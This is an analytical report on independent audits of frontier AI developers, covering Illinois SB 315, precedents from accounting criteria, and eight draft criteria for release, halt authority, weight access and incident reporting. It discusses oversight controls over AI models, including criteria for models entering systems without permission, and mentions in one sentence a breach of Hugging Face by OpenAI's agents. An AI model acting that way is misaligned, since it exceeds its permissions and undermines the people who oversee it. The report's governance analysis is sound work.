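Supporters of the European approach can point to progress. In the first round, half of the services received comments on their risk assessments, often because they had no formal process. By the second round, most had a general framework. The audits also forced platforms to write down benchmarks they might otherwise have kept vague, and the published reports let outsiders compare them. If the EU had waited for complete criteria, the audits might not have started yet.

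The fall in the share of negative conclusions, from 11% to 6%, is weaker evidence. Platforms may have behaved better, chosen easier benchmarks or found more lenient auditors, and the second round also included four services that were new to the audits. Without fixed criteria, nobody can tell which of these explains the fall.

The European experience suggests that early audits help identify which words in a law need a definition, but are a poor way to reassure the public. This weakness may be tolerable when the risk is that a platform sends notices late. When the risk is catastrophic, a positive conclusion based on a developer's own benchmark could encourage a regulator to scrutinize the developer less, and the mistake might be impossible to correct later.

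### What Illinois requires

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. New York's version required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

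Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places duties on large developers that closely resemble those in California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also hire an auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

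The auditor examines compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and summaries to the state about risks from models used inside the company. Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in section 15, outside the audit's stated scope. The omission is strange because a practitioner could easily use dated records to test whether the company met the deadline.

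The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The legislature did not set a level of assurance. It required audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the standards for auditing financial statements, not the attestation standards that would apply here. If a court or the state's attorney general read the phrase loosely, one developer could hire a firm for a full examination while another hired an evaluator that used its own method. Both audits might satisfy the law,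 and readers would have to compare the descriptions of method that each report must include.

The Act also does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer released twelve models in a year and published the required report on time for eleven. The report for the twelfth, its most capable model, was six weeks late. Two auditors who agreed on these facts could still sign opposite conclusions. One might decide that 11 out of 12 is substantial compliance, and the other that the developer failed in the one case that mattered.

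The Act gives nobody the power to settle such questions by writing audit criteria. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the reporting system and can recommend changes to the law, but its first yearly report is not due until January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. If federal rules meet several conditions, including an equivalent audit, the agency must designate them as rules that developers may follow instead. This could eventually bring in better criteria, but only if the federal government writes them.

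### Practical problems in the Illinois audit

A developer's duties to comply with a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028, so a firm hired that day for the first audit would have no past compliance to examine. The Act does not specify which period each audit covers or when the auditor must finish. The developer and the firm would have to agree on a period, and a sensible choice would be the whole of 2028, with a report in early 2029.

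The Act gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is better access than some developers have voluntarily offered evaluators. However, the Act refers to "materials", while the European rules also require access to staff, premises and test environments, so an auditor in Illinois should have interviews and tests written into the contract.

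The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. But an accounting firm must keep enough documentation to show that it followed its standards. It could perhaps leave sensitive working papers in a locked room at the developer's office, provided that the firm's reviewers and any later inspector had access. If the developer banned notes altogether, the firm could not show how it had reached its conclusion.

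The law also requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that affects security, which might include the risk thresholds used as criteria. Because the report must be published, the auditor cannot easily restrict it to readers who have those thresholds.

Even the state may not see the full text. The Act gives the agency and the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", but another section exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to have some. A firm would want to know which version they will receive before it named the state as an intended user.

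### What a firm could sign in Illinois

The table assumes that the firm has enough evidence and can give readers the criteria.

| What section 10 requires | Could a firm give an opinion on it as written? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers ten topics, and review it at least once a year | Yes |
| Publish a report with listed contents before or together with each new model | Yes, for new models; for "substantially modified" ones, only if the developer's framework defines the term clearly |
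| Publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with a justification | Yes, once someone defines a material change |
| Send the state a summary of any risk assessment of internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule | Yes |
| Comply with the framework | Only for rules that two teams would apply in the same way |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Only for statements of checkable fact, such as "outside experts tested this model" |
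| Substantially comply with the whole section | No, until someone defines "substantially" |

The detailed assessment of internal controls would also be a problem. The firm could describe the controls and report the results of its tests, but to give an opinion that they were good enough, it would need a benchmark, which the Act does not contain.

The developer and its auditor could try to fill these gaps themselves. They might agree that substantial compliance means no missing reports and none more than a week late. The auditor would have to test that definition like any other criterion and print it in its own report, and might then be able to sign. But the next developer and its auditor could agree to allow reports up to a month late, and Illinois would then have the same problem as Europe.

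### What a legislature can do about it

The simplest remedy is to put the criteria in the statute. Legislators can specify deadlines, required contents and who must approve a release. They could also define substantial compliance and say which breaches are always material, such as releasing a model without the required risk assessment. They are less qualified to write a test for biological weapons risk, and if they did, they might have to amend the law whenever the test became too easy.

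When a subject changes quickly, a legislature can let another body write the criteria. If that body follows a transparent process, its criteria would normally count as established. In Illinois the obvious candidate is the emergency management agency, though it would probably need to hire people who understand frontier models. The Act already makes developers pay the cost of administering it, so the state has a way to fund those hires. Delegation achieves little if the new criteria are as vague as the words they replace, such as "appropriate" in place of "adequate".

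A legislature can also delay the duty to obtain an opinion until the criteria have been in force for a full audit period. The developer then knows the criteria before it makes the decisions the auditor will judge, and the auditor doesn't have to apply them to releases that predate them.

Until then, the law can require findings. The state would choose the procedures, such as listing every model deployed during the year with the dates of its risk assessment, approval and launch, or repeating a sample of the developer's safety tests. An accounting firm could perform these as agreed-upon procedures if the state has staff who can interpret the findings. Any public copy should state clearly that the firm gave no opinion. The state would learn more from a table of dates than from a conclusion that depends on the developer's own definition of "substantially", although a developer might prefer a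 clean certificate.

Illinois could combine these options. It could require an opinion on deadlines and publications from the first year. For safeguards and internal controls, it could require findings at first, then an opinion once someone has issued criteria. It should also let an auditor state that it reached no conclusion on a duty and explain why, as European auditors have already done on the hardest duties. The Illinois Act does not provide for this, so a developer whose auditor declined to conclude could not be sure that it had met its duty to have an audit. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

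## How other fields obtained criteria that firms sign against

Illinois ordered audits of AI developers without asking anyone to write the criteria. Accountants have faced the same gap with other subjects, including companies' internal controls, computer systems and digital currencies, and somebody eventually wrote criteria for each. The work sometimes took many years, and the criteria often covered much less than people first asked for.

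### Internal control and section 404

American companies have had a legal duty to keep internal accounting controls since 1977. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act that year, after investigators found widespread questionable or illegal payments by companies. But people still used several definitions of internal control, so they had no common way to judge whether a company's controls worked.

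The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, recounts the origin of the COSO framework for internal control in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2003). In 1985 five accounting and finance associations sponsored the Treadway Commission, a private body that studied fraudulent financial reporting. Two years later it recommended that its sponsors develop a common reference point for internal control. The sponsors, known as COSO, published the framework in 1992.

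COSO's framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. It covers a company's operations, legal compliance and financial reporting. The GAO and others worried that management reports based on the framework would not properly cover the protection of assets from theft or misuse, so COSO published an addendum in 1994.

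Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's internal control over financial reporting, and the auditor to attest to that assessment. The SEC first proposed to take its definition of internal control from an auditing standard. Of the 25 commenters on the definition, 14 opposed it, and several complained that it gave managers no measure for deciding whether controls were effective. The American Bar Association warned that the rules could not work properly without such a measure.

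The SEC accepted this criticism. Its final rule requires managers to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment. The SEC took the four qualities of a suitable framework from AT 101, the accountants' attestation standard. It found that COSO qualified but did not make it compulsory, and named Canadian and British frameworks as other suitable examples.

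The SEC also decided how serious a flaw in a company's controls must be before managers can no longer call them effective. Even one "material weakness" is enough, meaning roughly a flaw that creates more than a fairly low risk that a material error in the accounts will go undetected. Managers must also state whether the controls are effective, because the SEC does not accept a statement that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. Illinois has no equivalent rule for deciding when a developer has "substantially complied".

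According to IAS Plus' *SEC requires reports on internal control with auditor attestation* (2003), the original timetable applied to large American companies for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2004. The SEC later gave smaller and foreign companies until years ending on or after July 15, 2006. In 2007 the SEC added its own definition of material weakness and revised the requirements for the auditor's report. The SEC was therefore still adjusting the rules several years after adopting them, even though the framework was already 11 years old when it did so.

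The SEC made the job easier by limiting its rule to controls over financial reporting. A few commenters wanted the rule to cover enterprise risk management and corporate governance too, but the SEC refused, partly because of the cost and partly because accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting. Frontier risk governance is much closer to those excluded areas than to financial reporting.

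Alphabet and Meta already fall under section 404 because they are listed companies, but readers learn very little about catastrophic risk from this. The SEC's definition includes controls against the theft of assets, and a model's weights might count as an asset. But it covers only thefts that could have a material effect on the financial statements. If a thief copied the weights and used them to attack a power grid, the developer's accounts might barely change.

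### From online shops to SOC 2

The criteria behind SOC 2 started with the much smaller problem of shoppers not knowing which websites to trust. In 1997 the AICPA launched WebTrust, a service in which accountants examined online businesses. The Journal of Accountancy compared it to shopping at an established store with a framed document on the wall. The only formal requirement for a licence to offer the service was a one-day seminar.

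In November 1999 the AICPA and the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants (CICA) added SysTrust, which covered business computer systems more generally. An accountant tested a system's reliability against four principles: availability, security, integrity and maintainability. Under version 1.0, the accountant could accept only engagements that covered all four.

That rule did not last long. In July 2000, AICPA and CICA's *SysTrust Principles and Criteria for Systems Reliability Version 2.0* (2000) proposed allowing reports on a single principle. This made the service easier to sell but also let a company with weak security ask for a report on availability alone. The public had one month to comment, until August 15.

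In 2003 the two institutes merged the criteria for both services. AICPA and CICA's *Suitable Trust Services Criteria and Illustrations* (2003) covered security, availability, processing integrity, online privacy and confidentiality, nearly the same five areas that SOC 2 covers today. The responsible AICPA committee, which could publish criteria without the approval of the AICPA's governing council, put the text out for public comment and declared the criteria suitable.

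An accountants' body therefore wrote the criteria, judged them suitable and licensed its members to sell the resulting reports. Outsiders could object during a public comment period, but it lasted only a month, in the middle of summer. This arrangement is easier to defend for website security, where customers can compare suppliers and switch, than for risks to people who aren't customers.

The 2003 text separates each criterion from examples of how a company might meet it. One criterion requires a designated person or group to review and approve the security policies periodically. Accountants can apply the word "periodically" because they share a good idea of how often a competent company reviews its passwords and access rules. In the accompanying example, a security officer reviews the policies every year and sends proposed changes to a committee. A company can use a different arrangement,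 but it must meet every applicable criterion to get an unqualified opinion.

arc42's *SOC 2* dates the introduction of SOC 2 itself to 2011, 14 years after WebTrust. The AICPA published another draft of the criteria in September 2016, as IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* records, and included the result in its 2017 guide. It revised the accompanying points of focus in 2022.

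Accepted criteria did not protect accountants from being sued. Under the SysTrust licence, the AICPA supplied the criteria "as is". Practitioners used them at their own risk and had to indemnify the AICPA against certain claims arising from their work.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a steady value, usually one dollar, by holding money or other assets in reserve. Holders want to know whether the reserve is large enough to back the tokens in circulation, but different issuers could count both the reserve and the tokens in different ways.

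Suppose two issuers have each created 100 million tokens and each hold $98 million in assets. The first leaves out 3 million tokens it has not yet sold, so it reports a surplus of $1 million. The second counts every token and reports a shortfall of $2 million. An accountant could check either calculation and find no mistakes, but holders could not use the reports to compare the two coins.

The AICPA wrote criteria to fix this. Accounting Today reports that the draft covered the tokens outstanding, the assets available to redeem them and the comparison between the two, and was meant to make issuers' disclosures more consistent. The draft also required issuers to disclose material events that might affect either number. The final version came out in March 2025, and AICPA & CIMA, the AICPA's joint association with a management accountants' institute, called it the first available framework for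 stablecoin issuers' reports.

An issuer whose numbers match on one day may still be unable to keep them matched. The AICPA therefore planned to publish a second draft for comment in April 2025, covering controls over token operations. It added the finished criteria on January 12, 2026, according to The Trusted Professional's *AICPA Updates Reporting Criteria on Stablecoin Operations Controls*. Journal of Accountancy's *Stablecoin reporting* describes this second part as a set of control objectives for issuers and practitioners.

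The AICPA has tried to connect its criteria with federal policy. When it published the second part, it pointed to policymakers' growing interest in how issuers manage reserves. The description of the PodRocket episode *Why stablecoin controls create a solid foundation in an evolving environment* presents the criteria as aligned with the GENIUS Act, the 2025 federal stablecoin law. But alignment is weaker than the recognition COSO received from the SEC, which stated in its own rule that COSO was suitable. A stablecoin issuer would get the same certainty only if a federal regulator did the same for the AICPA's criteria.

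Large accounting firms have started to sign reports on stablecoin reserves. Tether, a stablecoin company, had complained for years that the major firms would not audit it. Then Deloitte examined the first reserve report for USAT, a token Tether launched to comply with new American regulations. USAT had $17.6 million in assets for 17.5 million tokens, according to Accounting Today's *Stablecoin issuer Tether uses Deloitte for USAT reserve report*.

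The new regulations may have done more than any criteria to persuade Deloitte to sign, and crediting the AICPA would require checking Deloitte's letter for the criteria it used. The subject was also very well suited to accountants, since both sides of the comparison are countable amounts.

### Two German standards for AI

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. Auditors use ISAE 3000 to examine companies against it, as BDO's *ISAE 3000* explains. One such report, SEEBURGER's *Bescheinigung eines unabhängigen Wirtschaftsprüfers über die Prüfung nach ISAE 3000 Type 2* (2025), covers the design, implementation and effectiveness of the software company's controls from June 11 to December 10, 2025.

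Another, HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025), gives reasonable assurance on the cloud provider CloudFerro. Its English text gives two different start dates for the examined period, June 8, 2023 and July 1, 2023, so readers still need to check a report's basic facts even when the criteria are good.

In February 2021 the BSI extended C5 to AI. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) states that independent auditors can reliably assess the baseline of security it sets. AIC4 covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. For example, C5 requires a cloud provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. KPMG notes that a provider needs a valid C5 attestation before it can get one for AIC4.

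At least one company, Alibaba Cloud, reportedly completed an AIC4 audit (Data Centre Solutions, *Alibaba Cloud launches third data centre in Germany*). Alibaba Cloud's *Security compliance qualifications*, a February 2026 list for its AI platform, does not include AIC4. This is weak evidence that the attestation lapsed, because the list also omits C5, which the company had obtained. AIC4 reports are hard to count because auditors do not send them to the BSI.

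BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* states that no certification procedure exists for AIC4, although KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification". An AIC4 audit ends in a report, and the customer has to decide whether the service is secure enough for its own purposes.

A frontier developer could use AIC4 for an opinion on the security of a cloud service, but not on how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The BSI limited the catalogue to information security and included bias only where it affects security. An auditor could therefore use the catalogue to examine whether a provider had considered attacks that extract data from a model, but not whether the provider should have released a model that can help design a weapon.

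The BSI also wrote AIC4 mainly for techniques such as image classification and language processing. Frontier developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but the BSI did not focus on it. The BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly.

The BSI calls the extent to which anyone can audit a model's robustness "an open question". Robustness means roughly whether the model keeps working properly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. AIC4 therefore requires the provider to analyse the problem, take protective measures and explain their limits. For explainability, it lets the provider decide how much is needed. The criteria thus show readers the provider's process where the BSI could not set a standard for the result. A firm examining a frontier developer's safeguards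 is in a very similar position.

Germany's institute of auditors, the IDW, took a broader approach with its standard on AI systems, IDW PS 861. It issued a draft in February 2022 (Loitz, *Publikationshinweis*, PwC) and the final version in March 2023. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), reports under the standard follow ISAE 3000 and cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance.

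Under PS 861, the auditor works from management's description of an AI system and management's statement about that system. A developer could have its customer service assistant examined this way, and could perhaps include some safety laws under "legal requirements". But the opinion would still cover only one system, and it would be hard to include a decision about whether to train or release the next one.

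Rödl & Partner, an audit firm that recommends these examinations, does not name any company that has had one. Companies may be keeping the reports private. A regulator that wants to copy the German approach should ask the IDW's members how many reports they have signed and what went wrong, because a standard that firms seldom use gives much less evidence than one they use every year.

### The routes compared

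| | Who wrote the criteria | Time taken | Public process | Who recognised them | Opinion that became possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO | Five private accounting and finance associations | 5 years from recommendation to framework, then 11 until the SEC's rule | Enough to meet the SEC's due process test | The SEC, in 2003 | Whether internal control over financial reporting is effective |
| Trust Services Criteria | AICPA and CICA | About 6 years from WebTrust to the merged criteria, then 8 until SOC 2 | Published drafts, with one month for comments on SysTrust 2.0 | The AICPA, through its own committee | Whether controls over security and related areas meet the criteria |
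| Stablecoin criteria | AICPA | About 9 months from the planned second draft to the final control criteria | Published drafts of both parts | The AICPA | Whether reserves and tokens are fairly reported, and whether controls meet their objectives |
| AIC4 | BSI, a federal agency | In use since 2021, with updates on hold | Continuing invitation to send feedback | The BSI, for voluntary use | Whether an AI cloud service meets security criteria |
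| IDW PS 861 | Germany's institute of auditors | 13 months from draft to final standard | Published draft | The institute | Whether a described AI system meets the criteria |

The shorter times in the table leave out the work that came before the draft. A group that started at the beginning of 2027 and took as long as COSO did on its framework would finish in 2032, four years after developers in Illinois have to start hiring auditors. A group that worked as fast as the one behind the stablecoin criteria could be ready in time, but it would probably have to choose a subject nearly as easy to define.

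### What frontier risk shares with these subjects

Parts of a developer's work closely resemble the controls that COSO covers. Staff request access to model weights, someone approves or refuses, and the system keeps a log. Developers repeatedly approve releases, report incidents and review their frameworks. Managers can change these processes when they go wrong, and an auditor can test last year's decisions. If the criteria covered only these processes, the AICPA or a similar body could probably write them without a scientific breakthrough.

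The comparison is weaker when the criteria have to specify what a good decision is. The COSO framework described a practice that was already old. American accountants had published a definition of internal control in 1949, 43 years earlier. Frontier safety frameworks have existed for only a few years, and developers still rewrite their central promises. Criteria based on today's practice might make every developer follow a method that its inventors were about to drop.

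Financial reporting also had a long record of failures to learn from. The SEC investigated illegal payments in the 1970s, and the Treadway Commission studied fraudulent reporting in the 1980s. Auditors get further evidence each year, because an error in the accounts shows that a control failed. Developers have smaller failures to study, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but nobody can check a safeguard against biological attacks by counting the attacks that got through.

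An outside evaluator could supply part of what is missing. If the developer's own tests found no dangerous capability and METR then found one, the auditor would know that the developer's testing had failed at least once. This check still depends on the evaluator having enough time and a good test.

The lack of an agreed measure of harm is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Accountants measure an error in the same currency as the accounts, so they can compare a $10 million mistake with a $50 million profit. Similarly, a stablecoin issuer that is $2 million short knows how much money it has to find. But OpenAI and California do not agree on how many deaths or injuries make a catastrophe. Even if they did, a developer would need a way to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the chance of one.

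None of this prevents criteria for the routine parts, but it suggests that readers would put too much trust in opinions based on a framework as broad as COSO, covering everything from the board's attitude to the effectiveness of safeguards. The SEC had a broad framework available in 2003 but required opinions on only one part of it.

### Clean opinions and later failures

A sceptic could object that COSO did not end control failures. Companies have had to correct their accounts after an auditor approved their controls, so criteria for AI developers might give the public the same false comfort about a much worse danger.

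Some of this disappointment comes from expecting too much of the opinion. A bank can record every loan correctly and still collapse because it lent to people who couldn't repay. Its auditor's opinion on the controls over financial reporting would be correct even though depositors lost money. A careful AI developer could fail in the same way.

But controls over financial reporting also fail. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* states that people make mistakes, staff can collude to get around controls, and managers can override them. The SEC says that because these weaknesses are well known, a company can design safeguards that reduce the risk, though not eliminate it.

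That is a reasonable answer for accounts. Judging whether the opinions were worth their cost requires comparing how often controls failed with and without them, and a few famous scandals don't provide that comparison. A company that discovers an error can also publish corrected figures. Investors may lose a lot of money, but the company and its auditor can learn from the mistake and try again the next year. If a released model helps someone cause a pandemic, correcting the report will not undo the harm, so a failure rate that investors can tolerate may be far too high for AI developers.

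The warning about managers also applies differently to AI developers. In a finance department, a chief executive who wants to hide a loss usually has to get around a control, which leaves traces. At OpenAI, a leader who wants to launch a dangerous model may not need to override anything, because the process already lets the company's leaders decide. An auditor could examine every release in a year, find a valid approval for each, and sign a clean opinion that was correct under the criteria.

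## Writing criteria a firm could sign against

A valid approval shows only that somebody agreed to a release. Criteria written for an audit can require more, such as completed tests, a named person with the power to refuse, and a record of who objected. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI had no universally accepted auditing criteria detailed enough to use. The eight draft criteria in this section only illustrate what such a set could contain, and no standard-setter has issued them or firm tried them.

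### Narrowing the subject

If a developer asks for an opinion that it "manages catastrophic risk effectively", the firm has no benchmark for testing that claim. The two sides can agree on a testable one by asking which decisions matter most, who makes them and what records they leave. They might settle on the controls over eight matters: setting thresholds, releasing models, letting staff use them before release, stopping them, copying their weights, reporting incidents, informing the board and changing the rules.

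Most of these are governance controls, which are a practical place to start. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance. They judge that assurance about a model goes out of date fastest and costs a lot to obtain, because people keep finding new ways to attack models. They rate governance structures as slower to change and cheaper to audit. These ratings are not measurements, and they fit poorly when a developer rewrites its framework mid-year. Gomez and colleagues also find little evidence that anyone gives assurance on whether developers follow their frameworks.

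The period an examination covers also needs care. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that, in the 2025 paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada, the responsible party chooses the length of the period, perhaps six months or a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a year would cover three or four releases, and six months would cover one or two. A developer that chose its own period could also end it a week before a difficult launch. Using a full calendar year, with the next period starting the following day, would prevent that.

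The developer then describes what the firm will examine. The description should name every model that existed during the year, including those only staff could use, and the version of the framework in force on each date. It should also identify the people who hold each power, the computers that store the weights, and anything the developer has left out and why.

Finally, the chief executive and the head of safety sign a statement, for example:

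> From January 1 to December 31, 2027, we operated the controls in our description in accordance with the 2027 criteria. The appendix lists every deviation we know of.

The managers should not write that the company was in "substantial compliance" with the criteria. Paragraph A146 of ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, gives almost that wording as an example of imprecise language that may mislead users. They also need grounds for signing. An internal audit team that reports to the board, as Gomez and colleagues propose, could test the controls during the year and tell the managers what it found.

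### Eight draft criteria

A "major release" is the first time anyone outside the company can use a model with new weights, or an existing model with a safety filter removed or a new type of tool connected. The "safety officer" is a named executive who does not report to the head of product. The "test schedule" is a dated list of the tests each model must undergo, with the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

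| Draft criterion | Test | Evidence | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds.** Before the year begins, the board approves a threshold for each risk in the framework. Each threshold names a test, a score and the safeguards required once a model reaches that score. The developer records its reasons for the score and the comments of two outside experts. | Two audit teams separately apply each threshold to the same past results. | Board minutes, threshold documents, the experts' signed comments | A missing threshold, score or comment; late approval; a threshold so unclear that the teams disagree about who has reached it |
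| **Release.** The developer completes every test on the schedule, using the exact version that customers will get. The safety officer signs the evaluation report before the major release, and only if every required safeguard is in place. | Compare the dates for every major release, and check that the tested and released versions match. | Test logs, signed reports, server records, digital fingerprints of the model files | Release before signature; a skipped test; a different version; a missing safeguard |
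| **Internal use.** The safety officer signs an internal-use report before more than 50 employees can use a new model, or before the model can change company code without a person's approval. | For every model trained in the year, compare the date of first access with the signature. | Records of computing use, staff access logs, permissions given to AI agents | Access before signature; a trained model missing from the description |
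| **Authority to stop.** The safety officer and one other named person can each halt a release or withdraw a model within two hours. Only the board's risk committee can lift a halt, in writing. | Trace every halt in the year, and watch two unannounced drills. | Reporting lines, system permissions, drill timings, committee minutes | A halt that fails, takes too long or ends without the committee's decision |
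| **Weights.** Only people on an approved list can copy the weights of a model that the framework covers. A manager outside the person's team approves each name for at most 90 days. The company removes access within 24 hours when a person leaves or changes jobs. | Compare the system's permissions with the list and with staff records, and examine every large export. | Permission records, approvals, staff records, export logs | An unlisted account; an expired approval; late removal; an unexplained export |
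| **Incidents.** Staff tell the safety officer within 4 hours, and the risk committee within 24, after learning that a model entered a system without permission, that someone copied weights without approval, or that a required safeguard failed. | Search alerts, security tickets and staff complaints for events missing from the incident register, then compare times. | The register and the separate records used in the search | A missing or late report, whether or not the event did any harm |
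| **Board.** The risk committee, most of whose members are not employees, receives every report in which a model reached a threshold before the model's release. It records its decision, its reasons and any written objection from staff. | Match each report and objection to the committee's papers, and interview people who objected. | Committee papers, minutes, staff messages, interviews | A missing report, decision, reason or objection |
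| **Changes.** The board approves any change to a threshold, test or safeguard, and the developer publishes notice of it at least 30 days before it takes effect. A model keeps the rules that applied when its evaluation began, although stricter ones may apply sooner. | Compare every version of the framework, and trace which rules each model followed. | Version history, board minutes, dated copies of the website | Missing approval; late notice; a looser rule applied to a model already under evaluation |

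The draft criteria draw on published work. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation, override controls and weight protection among the things an internal audit team could examine. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should check that the version a developer evaluated matches the one it deployed. The requirement for measurable thresholds follows the EU Code of Practice.

The figures, such as 50 employees and 24 hours, are placeholders. They let two teams reach the same answer, but a developer could give 49 employees access to a dangerous model and still comply. Whoever issued the final criteria would have to justify each figure and check whether developers were staying just under it.

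The stop criterion includes drills because a safety officer might go all year without halting anything, and a written power that has never been used may not work in practice. A drill may reveal, for example, that the officer lacks the password. Similarly, the incident criterion applies whether or not harm results, because a company whose model enters a hospital's network and does no damage may simply have been lucky.

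A developer that updates its models every week would probably find this definition of a major release too broad. It could propose a narrower one, but the firm would then need to check what that one excludes, because a small amount of extra training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

### An invented engagement

Merrow, an invented developer, made eight major releases in 2027, and its auditor examined all of them. For seven, the safety officer signed the evaluation report one to nine days before release. The other model, Merrow 5, went live on June 8, and the officer signed its report two days later.

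To decide which opinion to give, the auditor needs more than the figure of seven out of eight (87.5%) and has to find out whether the tests had finished by June 8, what they showed, how the model got past the release system, who knew, and whether anyone told the board.

### Materiality when harm is rare and severe

Under paragraph A94 of ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. The standard gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. The practitioner has to consider how important the broken provision is and how it relates to the others.

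Several of the factors listed in the standard apply to Merrow 5, including how many people the matter affects, whether someone acted intentionally, how serious the consequences of a breach are, and what the company had previously told users. If Merrow had advertised that it never releases a model before evaluating it, even a short delay in the evaluation would matter more. Buying limited rather than reasonable assurance would not help Merrow, because materiality is the same for both.

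If an auditor measured materiality as expected harm, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, the answer would depend on the auditor's guess at the probability. Suppose an early release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths, which would surely be material. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is 0.01 deaths. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these probabilities.

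It would be better to settle most of the question in the criteria, which the standard allows. They could treat some deviations as material however rarely they occur:

- releasing a model before its tests are finished, or without a required safeguard
- overriding a halt
- copying weights without approval
- hiding an incident from the board

Other deviations, such as a late signature when the officer had already approved the completed tests, would be material only if they were deliberate or formed a pattern. The auditor would still have to list the smaller deviations and consider them together, because four late signatures in a year might show that staff treat the signature as a formality.

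Test scores create a different problem. Brown points out that accountants have no settled way to apply materiality to systems whose outputs vary from one run to the next. Suppose Merrow's threshold is a 5% rate of dangerous answers. Merrow counts 4 in 100 attempts, but the auditor repeats the test and counts 6. A difference this small often happens by chance, so the auditor cannot say that Merrow's figure was wrong.

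The test schedule can deal with this by requiring 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold. Four dangerous answers in 100 attempts only show that the rate is below about 9%, so Merrow could not claim to have passed. Eighty in 2,000 is also 4%, but it shows that the rate is below about 4.8%, which is just enough to pass.

### Three opinions on the same release

Each row gives a different invented history for Merrow 5. "The Statement" is the one signed by Merrow's managers.

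| Opinion | What the auditor found | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | All the tests had finished by June 6, with every result below its threshold. The officer approved the model in the release system on June 7 but did not sign the report until June 10. The auditor found no similar case. | "In our opinion, the Statement is fairly stated, in all material respects, based on the 2027 criteria." |
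| Qualified | Two tests were still running on June 8. A product manager launched the model using an emergency permission. Both results were later below their thresholds. The logs show no other use of the permission, which Merrow has removed. | "In our opinion, except for the release of Merrow 5 before its tests were complete, the Statement is fairly stated, in all material respects, based on the 2027 criteria." |
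| Adverse | The last test showed that the model had reached the cyberattack threshold, and a required safeguard was missing. The officer signed anyway and the model stayed online. Nobody told the risk committee. The release system had not checked for signatures since January. | "Because of the failures in release, incident reporting and board oversight described in our report, the Statement is not fairly stated based on the 2027 criteria." |

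The qualified and adverse opinions differ in how far the problem spread, not in the number of early releases, which was one in both cases. Under the standard, an effect is "pervasive" if it isn't confined to specific aspects of the information, represents a substantial proportion of the information, or is fundamental to users' understanding. In the qualified case, the problem was confined to one launch, whereas the launch in the adverse case exposed failures under three criteria and a release control that had been off for months.

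If Merrow had deleted the test logs for June, the auditor might not be able to tell these histories apart and would then have to qualify or disclaim its opinion.

Merrow could also admit the failure in its statement: "We complied with the criteria, except that we released Merrow 5 before its tests were complete." Under paragraph 77, the auditor would then ordinarily give a qualified or adverse opinion on the controls themselves. If the contract specifically required an opinion on the statement, the auditor could give an unqualified one, because the statement would be true, but would have to add a paragraph drawing attention to the admission. Readers could easily miss that paragraph, so whoever commissions the report should ask for an opinion on the controls.

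### What the opinion would not say

Even Merrow's unqualified opinion would not say that its models are safe or that its thresholds are right. ISAE 3000 requires the report to describe significant limitations where appropriate, and the auditor could print a paragraph like this next to the opinion:

> We did not examine whether Merrow's models are safe, whether its thresholds are strict enough, or whether its tests measure the dangers they are meant to. Our opinion does not cover any model, version or setting introduced after December 31, 2027.

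The draft criterion on thresholds requires Merrow to choose a score and explain it, but Merrow could still choose a dangerously high one. Criteria could prevent this by setting a minimum standard. A modest version would bar a developer from loosening last year's threshold unless an independent body agreed. This would stop developers from gradually weakening their thresholds, but it would favour those that started with loose ones. A stricter version would set the same test and score for every developer.

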